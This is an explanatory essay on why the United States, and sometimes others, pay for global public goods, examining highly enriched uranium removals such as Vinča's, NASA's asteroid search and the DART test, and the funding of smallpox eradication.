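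The weight of the uranium removed is a poor guide to the danger it posed, even though it might look like enough for a few hundred bombs at the IAEA's usual planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. The 13.5 kilograms that left Venezuela in 2026 were in spent fuel and enriched "to just above 20%", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026). They contained about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235. The NNSA's largest removal of HEU to the United States, nearly 700 kilograms, was from Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons. The count of 111 facilities also includes some that might have closed anyway.

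The work is cheap by the standards of defence spending. For fiscal year 2025, Congress provided $143 million for conversion and $38 million for removals, together less than 8 per cent of the NNSA's nonproliferation budget. These figures overstate the cost, because the conversion money also helps supply uranium for new American reactors.

### Vinča

The removal from the Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences, outside Belgrade, shows what such an operation involves. The institute built its main reactor with Soviet help in 1959, switched its fuel from 2 per cent to 80 per cent enriched uranium in 1976, and shut the reactor down in 1984. In the 1990s, when the director was letting underpaid staff clock in and leave for second jobs, the institute still had 48.4 kilograms of unused highly enriched uranium. That was barely enough for one crude bomb, though the American government, assuming a more sophisticated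 design, said it was enough for two and a half.

Stealing the uranium would have taken some effort, because it was in 5,046 small slugs, made mostly of aluminium, that weighed about 800 kilograms in total. The thief would then have had to dissolve the slugs in acid to extract the uranium, though experts thought anybody capable of building a bomb could do this.

American officials knew about the uranium by early 1995. They did not approach Belgrade while Slobodan Milošević was in power because they did not want to give him a bargaining chip. They asked Russia to take the fuel back, but Russia said it had no legal basis for doing so. In 2001 a new Yugoslav government handed Milošević over for trial, and the State Department saw an opportunity to remove the uranium.

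In return for the fresh HEU, the new government wanted help with Vinča's 2.4 tonnes of spent fuel, whose condition an IAEA official called "a horror story". In February 2002 American negotiators offered 700,000 dollars for the HEU, but the Serbian science minister, Dragan Domazet, refused to give it up unless somebody provided that help. The Americans left after two days without a deal.

The State Department had said the law did not allow it to pay for spent fuel. The available money was for material that someone could make into a weapon, and spent fuel did not seem to qualify. So the department had asked the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the private foundation set up by Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, to contribute up to $5 million. Days after the failed talks, an NTI representative went to Belgrade and reached an agreement in principle. Nunn said in a statement from NTI (2002)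 that he believed the project would not have gone forward without this money.

Bleek's figures for the whole arrangement are as follows:

| Purpose | Payer | US dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh HEU, including local transport | State Department | 720,000 |
| Transport casks and flight to Russia | State Department | 467,000 |
| Separating the uranium from the aluminium | State Department | 912,000 |
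| Diluting the uranium | Energy Department | about 400,000 |
| Spent fuel, waste and closing the reactor | NTI | up to 5,000,000 |
| Spent fuel, waste and closing the reactor | IAEA | about 2,000,000 |

The American government thus paid about $2.5 million of the $9.5 million total. The $700,000 was roughly the market value of the uranium in the fuel, but separating and diluting that uranium cost $1.3 million, so the fuel was commercially worthless. The contract described the payment as covering packaging and removal because American officials did not want to suggest to other owners that HEU had a price.

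On 22 August 2002, three convoys, two of them decoys, left Vinča for Belgrade airport while 1,200 armed guards protected the operation. A plane then flew the highly enriched uranium to Russia.

The legal obstacle may have been less firm than NTI believed. The State Department paid for the HEU from a fund with the power to set aside other laws. Officials later told Bleek that the government could have paid for the spent fuel work, although probably not quickly enough. They also worried that Congress would object and that other countries would expect the United States to clean up their nuclear waste.

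The spent fuel, which contained another 13 kilograms of HEU, stayed at Vinča until 2010. By then Serbia was paying a larger share. NS Energy lists $25 million in pledges for the contract to return the fuel to Russia, including $11 million from Serbia, $7 million from the United States and $3 million from Russia.

### Responsibility for old exports, or fear of terrorism?

The United States had exported highly enriched uranium around the world and was arguably responsible for removing it, which helps explain why the 1996 policy covered only American uranium. But suppliers' responsibility for their own fuel did not decide who paid. The United States charged its richer customers for taking back American fuel and paid Russia to take back Soviet fuel.

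Fear of nuclear terrorism fits the payments better, since a bomb would do the same harm whoever had enriched the uranium. Days after the Vinča removal, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn argued in the Los Angeles Times article *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen* that vulnerable material anywhere is a threat to everyone. Most of the American officials Bleek interviewed said their main worry about Vinča was theft by terrorists. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) also gives preventing nuclear terrorism as the programme's purpose, although an agency asking Congress for money has reason to stress the danger to Americans.

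The arithmetic also supports this explanation. Suppose again that a nuclear explosion in an American city would cost the United States a trillion dollars. The 2.5 million dollars the government spent at Vinča was worth it if it lowered the chance of such an explosion by as little as 1 in 400,000. So the United States could gain from paying even if it bore no responsibility for the uranium.

Russia could expect some of that benefit too, but had little reason to pay while the Americans were willing to. An IAEA official told Bleek that the United States was involved mainly for nonproliferation, the IAEA mainly for safety, and Russia "mainly to make money". Russia was also in a strong bargaining position because American officials were reluctant to send the Vinča fuel anywhere but Russia. Earlier shipments of HEU from Kazakhstan to the United States and from Georgia to Britain had caused political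 trouble.

Fear of nuclear terrorism explains the timing less well. Several officials played down the danger at Vinča, and those at the State Department said they acted when they did mainly because of the political opening. After the attacks of September 2001, the project stalled for months because the responsible office was busy with Afghanistan. The Venezuelan removal also followed a political change, coming four months after the United States ousted President Nicolás Maduro (American Nuclear Society, *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, 2026). The head of the NNSA called it a signal of "a restored and renewed Venezuela". The threat of nuclear terrorism made these removals worth paying for, but diplomacy strongly influenced which uranium the United States removed first.

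### When the owner refuses

Progress has slowed. NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* lists no country as cleared in the eight years before Venezuela was. The Energy Department aimed to convert one facility or confirm its closure in fiscal year 2026, and for 2027 it plans to deal with 15 kilograms of material from partner countries.

As with the Russian storerooms, the remaining danger depends on who might steal the uranium. If ten sites each have a 1 per cent chance of an employee stealing enough for a bomb over the next decade, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10 per cent. Clearing nine of the sites cuts it to 1 per cent. This helps much less against an organised group that can choose its target, especially if the tenth site was already the easiest to rob.

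The owner of that tenth site may refuse for reasons that have little to do with the uranium's market price. NTI's negotiator told Bleek that HEU gives an institute prestige and lets its scientists "play in a different arena". Two Vinča scientists wrote to Belgrade newspapers that the fuel was the only valuable thing left in their field. Their letters had little effect because most of the country was on holiday, but at another time they might have stopped the removal. A government may also want to keep the uranium in case it decides to build a bomb.

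Offering more money can make bargaining harder. If a removal is worth 50 million dollars to the United States and costs 3 million, an owner who knows this can hold out for most of the remaining 47 million. Other owners may then demand as much. Bleek recognises this danger but cites William Potter, a nonproliferation expert, who considers even a multimillion-dollar package a bargain compared with the alternatives. Threats can also work. In the final talks over Vinča, the Americans implied that other aid depended on a quick agreement. But Bleek warns that pressure could lead reluctant governments to refuse to negotiate.

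An owner may also refuse because there is no suitable LEU fuel for the reactor. The United States is poorly placed to insist that nobody needs HEU, because the NNSA still supplies it for some civilian uses, according to an August 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Russia has supplied HEU fuel for Chinese reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, and the American programmes don't cover that trade.

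Research at Venezuela's reactor ended in 1991. Nobody needed the uranium after that, but it stayed there for 35 years. After Maduro's fall, the Americans and their partners removed it within six weeks of their first visit to the site.

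## Why does the United States pay for most of the search for dangerous asteroids?

The United States needs hardly any consent or help from other governments to look for asteroids, because a telescope in Arizona can search much of the sky. Removing uranium from another government's reactor, by contrast, requires that government's consent. So of all the cases in which one state has paid to protect everyone, the asteroid search comes closest to the simple model, in which a government decides by comparing its own gain with the cost.

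Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 50 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter May 2026* reports 41,608 known near-Earth asteroids. Most are too small to do much damage, but one 140 metres wide could devastate a region, and one more than a kilometre wide could cause a global catastrophe.

### From a moving dot to a probability

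A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night. The stars keep their positions relative to each other, but an asteroid shifts slightly between pictures, and software picks out the points that have moved. The Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii take four 45-second exposures, 20 minutes apart (Landis, Johnson and Fast, *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*).

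The survey sends these positions to the NASA-funded Minor Planet Center, which collects observations worldwide. The Center calculates and publishes a first orbit. Other telescopes, including some owned by amateurs, then look for the object again, because one night's observations fit many different orbits. If the object comes close enough to Earth, radar can measure its distance and speed.

The Center for Near Earth Object Studies, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then calculates a more precise orbit and checks for impacts over the next century. In essence, it projects forward every orbit that fits the observations and calculates what share hit the Earth. If 100 out of 10,000 equally plausible orbits do, the impact probability is 1 per cent.

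The estimated probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth often rises before it falls to zero. Suppose that on a certain date an asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The probability is then about 1 per cent. If new observations cut the line to a third of its length and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3 per cent. If the next observations leave the Earth off the line, it drops to zero.

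Asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey, discovered it in December 2024. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, describes what happened next. An automatic monitoring system found that the asteroid might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability gradually rose and in January 2025 passed 1 per cent, the level at which NASA must alert the White House, Congress and other departments. NASA also notified the United Nations through an international warning network that it coordinates. In February, further observations reduced the probability to almost nothing.

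Anyone can use the result of such a calculation, because an asteroid that misses the Earth misses every country. A second catalogue of the same asteroids would add little, so the search is close to being a single-best-effort good. It isn't a perfect example, because telescopes in the north can't see the whole southern sky. ATLAS added sites in Chile and South Africa in 2022 to help cover it.

NASA could in principle keep its asteroid catalogue secret, so other countries benefit partly because it chooses to publish. Publishing is also useful to NASA because, as it points out, open data lets other astronomers compare their results with its own, and it relies on many of them for follow-up observations.

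### Two goals and a small budget

In 1992 NASA proposed a network of six telescopes that would cost about 50 million dollars to build and 10 to 15 million a year to run, but nobody built it. In 1998, four years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide within ten years. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20 per cent, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA couldn't afford a purpose-built network, so it adapted old telescopes that had little other use, and it reached 90 per cent at the end of 2010. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of these asteroids as found and estimates that 50 remain, so the search is about 95 per cent complete.

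The second goal is much harder because smaller asteroids are fainter and far more numerous. In 2005 the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act gave NASA until 2020 to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent, up from 24 per cent in September 2014. At that pace it would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s. These percentages depend on an estimate of how many asteroids exist, so they vary between sources. In February 2026, for example, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located about 40 per cent of roughly 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026).

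The search has been cheap. An audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General put its budget at 4 million dollars in fiscal year 2009 and 40 million in 2014. The observation programme had 41 million in 2025, which is less than in 2014 after inflation. Most of the new money has gone to spacecraft, and NASA's total budget for planetary defence was 135.5 million in 2023. In May 2025 the office in charge had one full-time civil servant.

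Just over 30,000 near-Earth objects were known when Landis and colleagues wrote, and by their count NASA-funded surveys had discovered more than 98 per cent of them. The share was also 98 per cent in 2013, according to Astronomy's *Ten thousandth near-Earth object unearthed in space*. But these figures count only first sightings, and leave out the foreign astronomers who helped to determine the objects' orbits.

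The American share of the money must be lower than 98 per cent, because others also spend on this work. ESA runs its own centre for calculating orbits and impact risks. It is also setting up wide-field telescopes and plans to launch a space telescope in the mid-2030s, according to Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів* (2026). Its Hera mission, which is studying the asteroid that NASA struck in 2022, cost about 360 million euros, equal to several years of NASA's observation budget. Japan scheduled its Hayabusa2 spacecraft to fly past a near-Earth asteroid in July 2026, and China has announced a deflection test of its own. Much of this work is also planetary science, so it is hard to say how much of each country's spending should count as protection.

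### What the search is worth to Americans

The expected loss from asteroids each year is the number of impacts per year, times the deaths per impact, times the value of a statistical life. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay 100 dollars to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. American agencies use a value of a little over 10 million dollars.

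Suppose an asteroid over a kilometre wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years and kills 2 billion people. Astronomers usually estimate a frequency close to this, but the death toll is little more than a guess, because nobody knows how badly harvests would fail. Suppose also that an asteroid between 140 metres and a kilometre wide hits once every 20,000 years and kills 200,000 people on average. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so about 4 per cent of the expected deaths are American.

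The table compares the loss before any search with the loss from the asteroids that had not been found by August 2025. These were about 5 per cent of the larger asteroids and 57 per cent of the smaller ones, and the table counts them as being as dangerous as the rest of their group. It values every life at 10 million dollars, which is more than poorer countries would pay but doesn't affect the American figures.

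| Asteroids | World deaths a year | World loss a year (millions of dollars) | US deaths a year | US loss a year (millions of dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1 km, before the search | 4,000 | 40,000 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Over 1 km, still missing | 216 | 2,160 | 9 | 87 |
| 140 m to 1 km, before the search | 10 | 100 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 140 m to 1 km, still missing | 6 | 57 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

On these assumptions, the first search was easily worth it for the United States, even if it paid the whole cost. The network NASA proposed in 1992 would have cost up to 200 million dollars over ten years, or perhaps 500 million at today's prices. The expected American loss from impacts over the same ten years was 16 billion dollars, so the network only had to prevent about 3 per cent of that loss to cover its cost.

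It is less clear how much of the loss a catalogue can prevent. The search saves lives only if an asteroid is coming and somebody has the time and means to deflect it or prepare for the impact. According to NASA, no known asteroid over 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years, so the search has so far only reassured people.

The case for the United States paying alone becomes much weaker once NASA has found most of the large asteroids. NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor, for about 1.6 billion dollars, to find most of the others. The undiscovered asteroids would cost the United States about 89 million dollars a year on average. Over a century, roughly as far ahead as NASA checks for impacts, that is 8.9 billion dollars without discounting future losses. NEO Surveyor would have to prevent 18 per cent of those losses to be worth its cost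 to the United States.

Nearly all of that 8.9 billion dollars comes from the 50 or so large asteroids not yet found, which are probably among the smallest in that group because bigger asteroids are easier to see. If an impact by one of them would kill 200 million people instead of 2 billion, the American loss over the century falls to 1.1 billion dollars. The telescope would then cost the United States more than it could gain, even if the telescope prevented every death. The loss to the whole world would still be about 27 billion dollars, so the world would have good reason to build it.

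Success can therefore remove the incentive to act alone. The early searches dealt with most of the danger cheaply, so later ones cost more to deal with a smaller danger. The calculation leaves out property damage and any value Americans place on foreign lives, and counting these could make NEO Surveyor worthwhile for the United States after all. The search is also popular. In a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans called monitoring dangerous asteroids a top priority for NASA.

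The first search would also have been worth its cost to the European Union or China, even if their governments valued a life at half the American figure. The European Union has more people than the United States, and China has about four times as many. The value of the search therefore doesn't explain why the United States paid for it rather than one of them. Each government could have waited for another to act. The United States already had suitable telescopes and a large space agency, and once Congress had given NASA the task, the others could expect the search to happen. A second survey would then have been useful mainly for finding the asteroids that NASA missed.

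### Why NASA missed the 2020 deadline

The 2025 audit found that NASA had not funded the survey adequately to meet the 2020 deadline. If the early search was such a bargain, it is surprising that the United States did not pay for the whole search.

One reason is that planetary defence competes for money with missions to Mars and other planets, inside a part of NASA whose main purpose is scientific discovery. The people who divide NASA's budget are not weighing expected American deaths against the cost of telescopes, and according to the audit, some scientists did not regard planetary defence as valuable research. The inequality sB > C treats the state as a single decision-maker, but here the benefit would go to the whole country while the cost came out of one agency's science budget.

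NEO Surveyor is a space telescope designed to detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones that reflect little light. From its position 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, it will also be able to look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. NASA passed over an earlier version in a 2015 competition for science missions. It committed to building the telescope only in November 2022, nearly two years after the deadline for finding asteroids that the telescope would have helped it meet.

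Even then, the telescope project received only 90 million of the 174 million dollars it needed for fiscal year 2023. Funding constraints pushed the planned launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028, and the delay raised the estimated cost from about 1 billion dollars to 1.6 billion.

Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA and gave the telescope $300 million. On 26 October NASA (2026) reported that the sunshade was ready. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives September 2027 as the planned launch date. NASA expects the telescope to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years. It aims to reach 90 per cent after 10 to 12 years, around 2038 to 2040, which would be about two decades late.

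Asteroids still pass the Earth without warning. In June 2020, one between 50 and 200 metres wide came closer than the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only after it had gone by. According to the audit, an impact would have released as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT and levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

### Pushing an asteroid aside

For years, the United States spent very little on preparing for an asteroid found to be on a collision course with Earth. In 2014, only $1 million of the asteroid defense program's $40 million budget went to planning for deflection or evacuation, according to *NASA asteroid defense program falls short* (2014). NASA later spent a little over $300 million on the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) to test whether crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid could change its path.

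DART's target was Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. The pair made a convenient test because astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the collision. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit Dimorphos at about 14,000 miles per hour. The impact shortened the asteroid's orbit, which had taken just under twelve hours, by about 33 minutes, according to HuffPost's *La NASA admite que no hay suficiente dinero para protegernos*.

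The test showed that the method can work, but a real deflection would also need time. If a collision changes an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second, and we ignore the details of its orbit, the asteroid will be about 6,300 kilometres from its original path after ten years, but only 630 kilometres after one. The ten-year distance is roughly the radius of the Earth. A small spacecraft can therefore be enough if the asteroid is found early, but evacuation may be the only option if it is found late. Nancy Chabot, who led the mission, has pointed out that NASA has no second DART ready to launch.

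A state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle also push one towards it, but an asteroid would make a poor weapon. The attacker would need one that was already going to pass close by, and might have to wait years for it to arrive. Astronomers in other countries could notice the change in its orbit and work out where it was heading.

A failed or partial deflection is a more realistic worry. If an asteroid is heading for one country and a push moves it too little, it could hit another country instead. The government that owned the spacecraft would have to decide which way to push, and its choice might kill people who had been safe. For a large asteroid, or one found late, the best option might be a nuclear explosion in space, and a rival could reasonably fear that a state preparing for such an explosion was also developing a weapon. A telescope raises neither problem,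 so other countries have much less reason to object when the United States pays for the search.

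## Did the superpowers pay for smallpox eradication because it saved them money?

The asteroid search protects people from a disaster that may never come, but smallpox cost rich countries money every year, even after they had eliminated it at home. A government could therefore estimate what it would save if the disease disappeared.

Smallpox was a viral disease whose most common form killed about a third of the people who caught it and scarred most survivors for life. The industrialised countries had eliminated it by the 1950s. But in the mid-1960s it still caused 10 to 15 million cases a year in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion people, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history by Frank Fenner and colleagues (1988). In January 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last natural outbreak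 was in Somalia in October 1977.

### Vaccinating against a disease that had gone

An infected traveller could bring smallpox back into a country that had eliminated it. Britain spent 3.8 million dollars controlling imported outbreaks in 1962 and 1963. Rich countries therefore kept vaccinating their own people, and they could not set an end date, because babies are born without immunity and the vaccine's protection weakens over time.

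Eradication would let the superpowers stop vaccinating. The smallpox virus lived only in people, and nobody carried it for long, so once the last patient had recovered or died, every country could stop, including those that had paid nothing towards the campaign.

The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the cost of vaccination in the United States in 1968 at about 75 cents per person, or roughly $150 million, including indirect costs such as time off work. Doctors and nurses gave 5.6 million first vaccinations and 8.6 million repeat vaccinations, which cost $92.8 million, or about $6.50 each. Complications led 8,024 people to seek medical attention. Nine of them died and four were permanently disabled, in a year when smallpox itself killed no Americans.

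The same source puts the cost to all industrialised countries at about $350 million a year. Countries where smallpox was still endemic lost at least $1 billion a year, mostly because people died before or during their working lives. The $1 billion figure is very rough because it is extrapolated from a single Indian estimate. But it suggests that poor countries would receive about three quarters of the world's benefit from eradication, and the United States about 11 per cent.

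### Who paid

The campaign was cheap for what it achieved. WHO first planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in endemic countries, at about ten cents a person. Its staff then found it more effective to search for cases, isolate the patients and vaccinate the people around them. A new two-pronged needle also used only a quarter as much vaccine and cost five dollars per thousand.

Most of what we know about the money comes from the official history. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who directed the campaign, co-wrote it, so he was partly judging his own work, but the history gives detailed accounts and discloses their gaps. In *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, Fenner and colleagues put international spending at about $98 million. The table combines their figures for contributions with the Center for Global Development's figure for the endemic countries.

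| Source of money, 1967–1979 | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Endemic countries | about 200 |
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 |
| United States | 25.0 |
| Sweden | 15.7 |
| Soviet Union | 8.8 |
| All other donors | 17.5 |

The endemic countries thus paid about two thirds of the total, though this is the least certain number in the table. The Center also says they spent about $10 million a year, which would make $130 million over thirteen years. Even then, they would have paid more than half of the total.

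Sweden contributed nearly two dollars for each of its roughly 8 million people, while the United States contributed about 12 cents per person.

The American figure leaves out the country's share of WHO's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues. The United States paid about a third of these dues. Adding a third of the $33.6 million from that budget brings its total to roughly $36 million, or 12 per cent of the whole cost. On these figures, the United States paid roughly in proportion to what it gained, rather than buying eradication for everyone else. The endemic countries, which gained the most, also paid the most.

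The Soviet figure is probably much too low, because most of the Soviet contribution was vaccine, and donors set the value of their own gifts. They valued vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, when production in industrialised countries cost $30 to $40. Between 1958 and 1979, the Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses directly to other countries, and the United States gave more than 190 million. At the production cost in industrialised countries, the Soviet doses would have been worth between $42 million and $56 million, more than the United States gave even with its dues included. Some of the doses date from before 1967, and Soviet production may have been cheaper. This therefore doesn't prove that the Soviet Union gave more than the United States, but their ranking depends heavily on the price of a dose.

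The donated vaccine did not cover the need. Healio (2013) reports that the campaign expected to use 300 million doses a year and that the two superpowers promised 75 million. Laboratories in the endemic countries had to make most of the rest, and by 1971 they were producing about 250 million doses a year. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), credits the Soviet Union with nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used in the campaign. But the two billion appears to count only donated vaccine, in which case the Soviet share of all the vaccine used was considerably smaller.

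The United States came closest to paying for everything in western and central Africa. From 1967 it supplied 20 countries in the region with vaccine, vehicles, equipment and advisers. The African governments paid their own staff, and WHO covered petrol and vehicle repairs, which the American programme did not fund. These were small sums, but vaccination teams couldn't reach villages without petrol. Within two years, 17 of the region's 21 countries were free of smallpox, and the last cases there occurred in 1970.

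### The 26-day claim

The Center for Global Development repeats a claim that every 26 days the United States saves as much as it contributed in total to smallpox eradication. It attributes the figure to a 1985 publication by Lawrence Brilliant, an American physician who had worked on the campaign in India, but doesn't say how he calculated it.

The claim doesn't match the figures above. At $150 million a year, the United States saves about $11 million in 26 days, less than half of the $25 million it gave directly. It would take 61 days to recover the $25 million, or 88 days to recover $36 million if its dues are included.

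Brilliant could have reached 26 days in several ways. He may have counted only the American share of WHO's regular budget, about $11 million. He may have adjusted the $150 million in savings for inflation, which would raise it to about $355 million, since American prices rose by a factor of about 2.4 between 1968 and 1980. Or he may have used the $350 million that all industrialised countries were spending, which would credit the United States with other countries' savings. Each method gives 26 or 27 days, so we can't tell from the result which one he used.

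The case for paying depends much more on how much of the saving required complete eradication than on whether the money came back in one month or three. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating its public in 1972, when smallpox was still circulating in Asia and Africa. This was safe partly because the campaign had cleared the disease from many countries. But Americans were already saving much of the money five years before the last case, and would not necessarily have lost that saving if the campaign had stalled.

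### What Moscow and Washington wanted

Savings were central to the original proposal, which the Soviet Union made in 1958. Viktor Zhdanov, its deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, to eradicate smallpox worldwide. He argued that countries without the disease were spending large sums to protect themselves, and that a joint campaign would cost less than vaccinating for ever. The Assembly included this argument in its resolution.

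The Soviet Union had a direct interest in eradicating smallpox abroad. It had stopped the disease from spreading at home in 1936, but it shared long borders with Iran and Afghanistan, where smallpox was still common. In *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, Fenner and colleagues count 537 Soviet cases between 1950 and 1957, which resulted from infections brought in from other countries.

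The Soviet Union also had diplomatic reasons for proposing smallpox eradication. It had withdrawn from WHO's work in 1948, and Zhdanov was in the first delegation it had sent to the Assembly in ten years. His visit fitted the new Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. WHO was then running a campaign against malaria, funded largely by the United States, and the Soviet Union had no part in it. Manela describes the smallpox proposal as an attempt to seize the initiative in international health.

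The American delegates stayed silent when the Assembly discussed the proposal in 1958 and 1959. Without American support, the campaign had hardly any money, and for several years one medical officer ran it from Geneva. The American government decided to support the campaign in 1965, but Americans were already paying for vaccination in 1958, so the prospect of saving that money can't explain the change.

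By 1965, the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists had begun to recommend smallpox as a better target. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. The United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted an initiative to mark it. Manela thinks smallpox eradication suited him because it was fairly cheap and uncontroversial. In May, Johnson announced that the United States would help end the disease by 1975.

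The programme grew out of a measles vaccination campaign that the American aid agency was already funding in western Africa. Each dose cost more than a dollar, and Henderson and his colleagues at the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the government's public health laboratory in Atlanta, thought African governments would be unable to continue once the aid ended. They proposed adding smallpox, because vaccination could stop once the disease was eradicated. The White House liked the idea and announced the larger plan in November 1965. Fenner and colleagues call the American commitment "less a product of rational policy analysis than a reluctantly accepted by-product" of the measles campaign.

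Officials also defended such programmes at home as a weapon in the Cold War, and one said in a speech that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". But Johnson presented the same work to foreign audiences as a way to rise above the Cold War.

The two governments could cooperate partly because they worked through WHO. Manela argues that neither wanted to give the other credit for a success, but both could let WHO have it. Henderson depended on Soviet vaccine and handled complaints about its quality privately. After the first announcements, senior politicians on both sides lost interest, which left health officials free to cooperate. But while the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, it was also secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

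Some people did argue that eradication would save money. Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak epidemiologist who directed WHO's work on communicable diseases, calculated that rich countries would recover the extra spending within three years of eradication. He used this argument to persuade WHO's director-general to set up a smallpox unit. But the American government did not have a good estimate of its own savings. When WHO's Executive Board compared costs in January 1966, the United States put its vaccination costs at $20 million a year. Later studies found that they were almost $150 million. If the United States had decided on eradication to save money, it would probably have worked out its savings more carefully first.

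### The vote of 1966

The clearest evidence comes from a dispute over WHO's budget. The director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked for an extra $2.4 million for smallpox in 1967, of which the United States would pay $801,660. Even on the low estimate of $20 million, the United States was spending about 25 times that amount each year on vaccination at home.

Yet both superpowers tried to reduce the request. The United States proposed $1.4 million for smallpox eradication, while the Soviet Union supported a French proposal for about $1 million. The American proposal would have saved the United States about $340,000 a year at its usual share. Candau's budget passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed, which was the narrowest margin for any budget in WHO's history. Developing countries supplied most of the votes.

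The rich countries objected to Candau's full budget on a principle that had little to do with smallpox. The budget would have raised WHO's spending by about 16 per cent in a year, and France argued that it should not grow faster than the economies of the countries that paid for it. The United States held that WHO should give technical advice and that equipment and supplies should come from voluntary gifts. A government that gives voluntarily can choose the country and the project and can stop when it likes, whereas a majority of poorer states can decide how much it pays in compulsory dues.

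Candau may not have wanted his large smallpox budget request to pass. He privately doubted that eradication was possible and feared that another failure after malaria would damage WHO. When rich countries complained about the cost, he offered to cut the request. Manela suggests that it was a bargaining position, intended to show the United States that it would have to pay if it insisted on eradication. But the developing countries voted for the full amount.

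### A bargain that nearly ran out of money

*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds that eradication had a global benefit-cost ratio above 400 to 1. A rough check suggests that the ratio depends on which costs one counts, though the investment was exceptional either way. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a saving of $1.35 billion a year for ever has a present value of about $45 billion. That is about 460 times the $98 million in international aid, but only about 150 times the full cost of nearly $300 million.

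Barrett finds it puzzling that the programme had trouble raising money. Eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that it succeeds only if every country eliminates the virus, so rich countries had a strong reason to help those too poor to do so themselves. The United States alone saved more in one year than the entire $98 million in aid, so it would have gained even if it had had to pay all of it.

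But the campaign was short of money almost throughout, even when success was close. In July 1975, its staff estimated that they needed about $5 million on top of WHO's regular budget by the end of 1977, but they could count on only $2.1 million. The missing $2.9 million was about what Americans had spent on smallpox vaccination in one week of 1968. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that the money for Bangladesh would run out at the end of March and the money for Ethiopia in April or May. He added that one would have expected "all sorts of support at this time".

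Doubts about whether eradication was possible explain much of the early difficulty. Suppose that in 1966 the United States had considered paying all of the $48.5 million in international aid that WHO then thought necessary. By the American estimate, eradication would save the country $20 million a year, or $400 million over twenty years. Ignoring interest, paying would have made sense if the chance of success was above 12 per cent, and many experts who had watched the malaria campaign fail might have put it lower. At the true figure of $150 million a year, a 2 per cent chance would have been enough, so the low estimate made eradication look like a much worse gamble than it was.

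Doubt explains the shortage of 1975 and 1976 less well, because by then the campaign had cleared smallpox from South America and almost all of Asia. Fenner and colleagues say donations were still almost as hard to get as before.

Free-riding among the rich countries fits this period better. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises part of Barrett's explanation, which is that eradication was in the donors' interest but each was tempted to leave the payment to others. This is the game of Chicken again. Waiting was not very risky for any one government, because the staff in Geneva were asking all the others for money at the same time.

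The pattern of giving supports this explanation. The governments did eventually pay, often late and after repeated appeals. The campaign came close to running out of cash in 1975 and 1976, the two years when voluntary contributions through WHO's smallpox account were highest, at $10.5 million and $9.4 million. Part of the problem was that donors reserved almost all of the money for particular countries. Sweden gave more than $9 million for India between 1974 and 1976, but Henderson could not move that money to Ethiopia.

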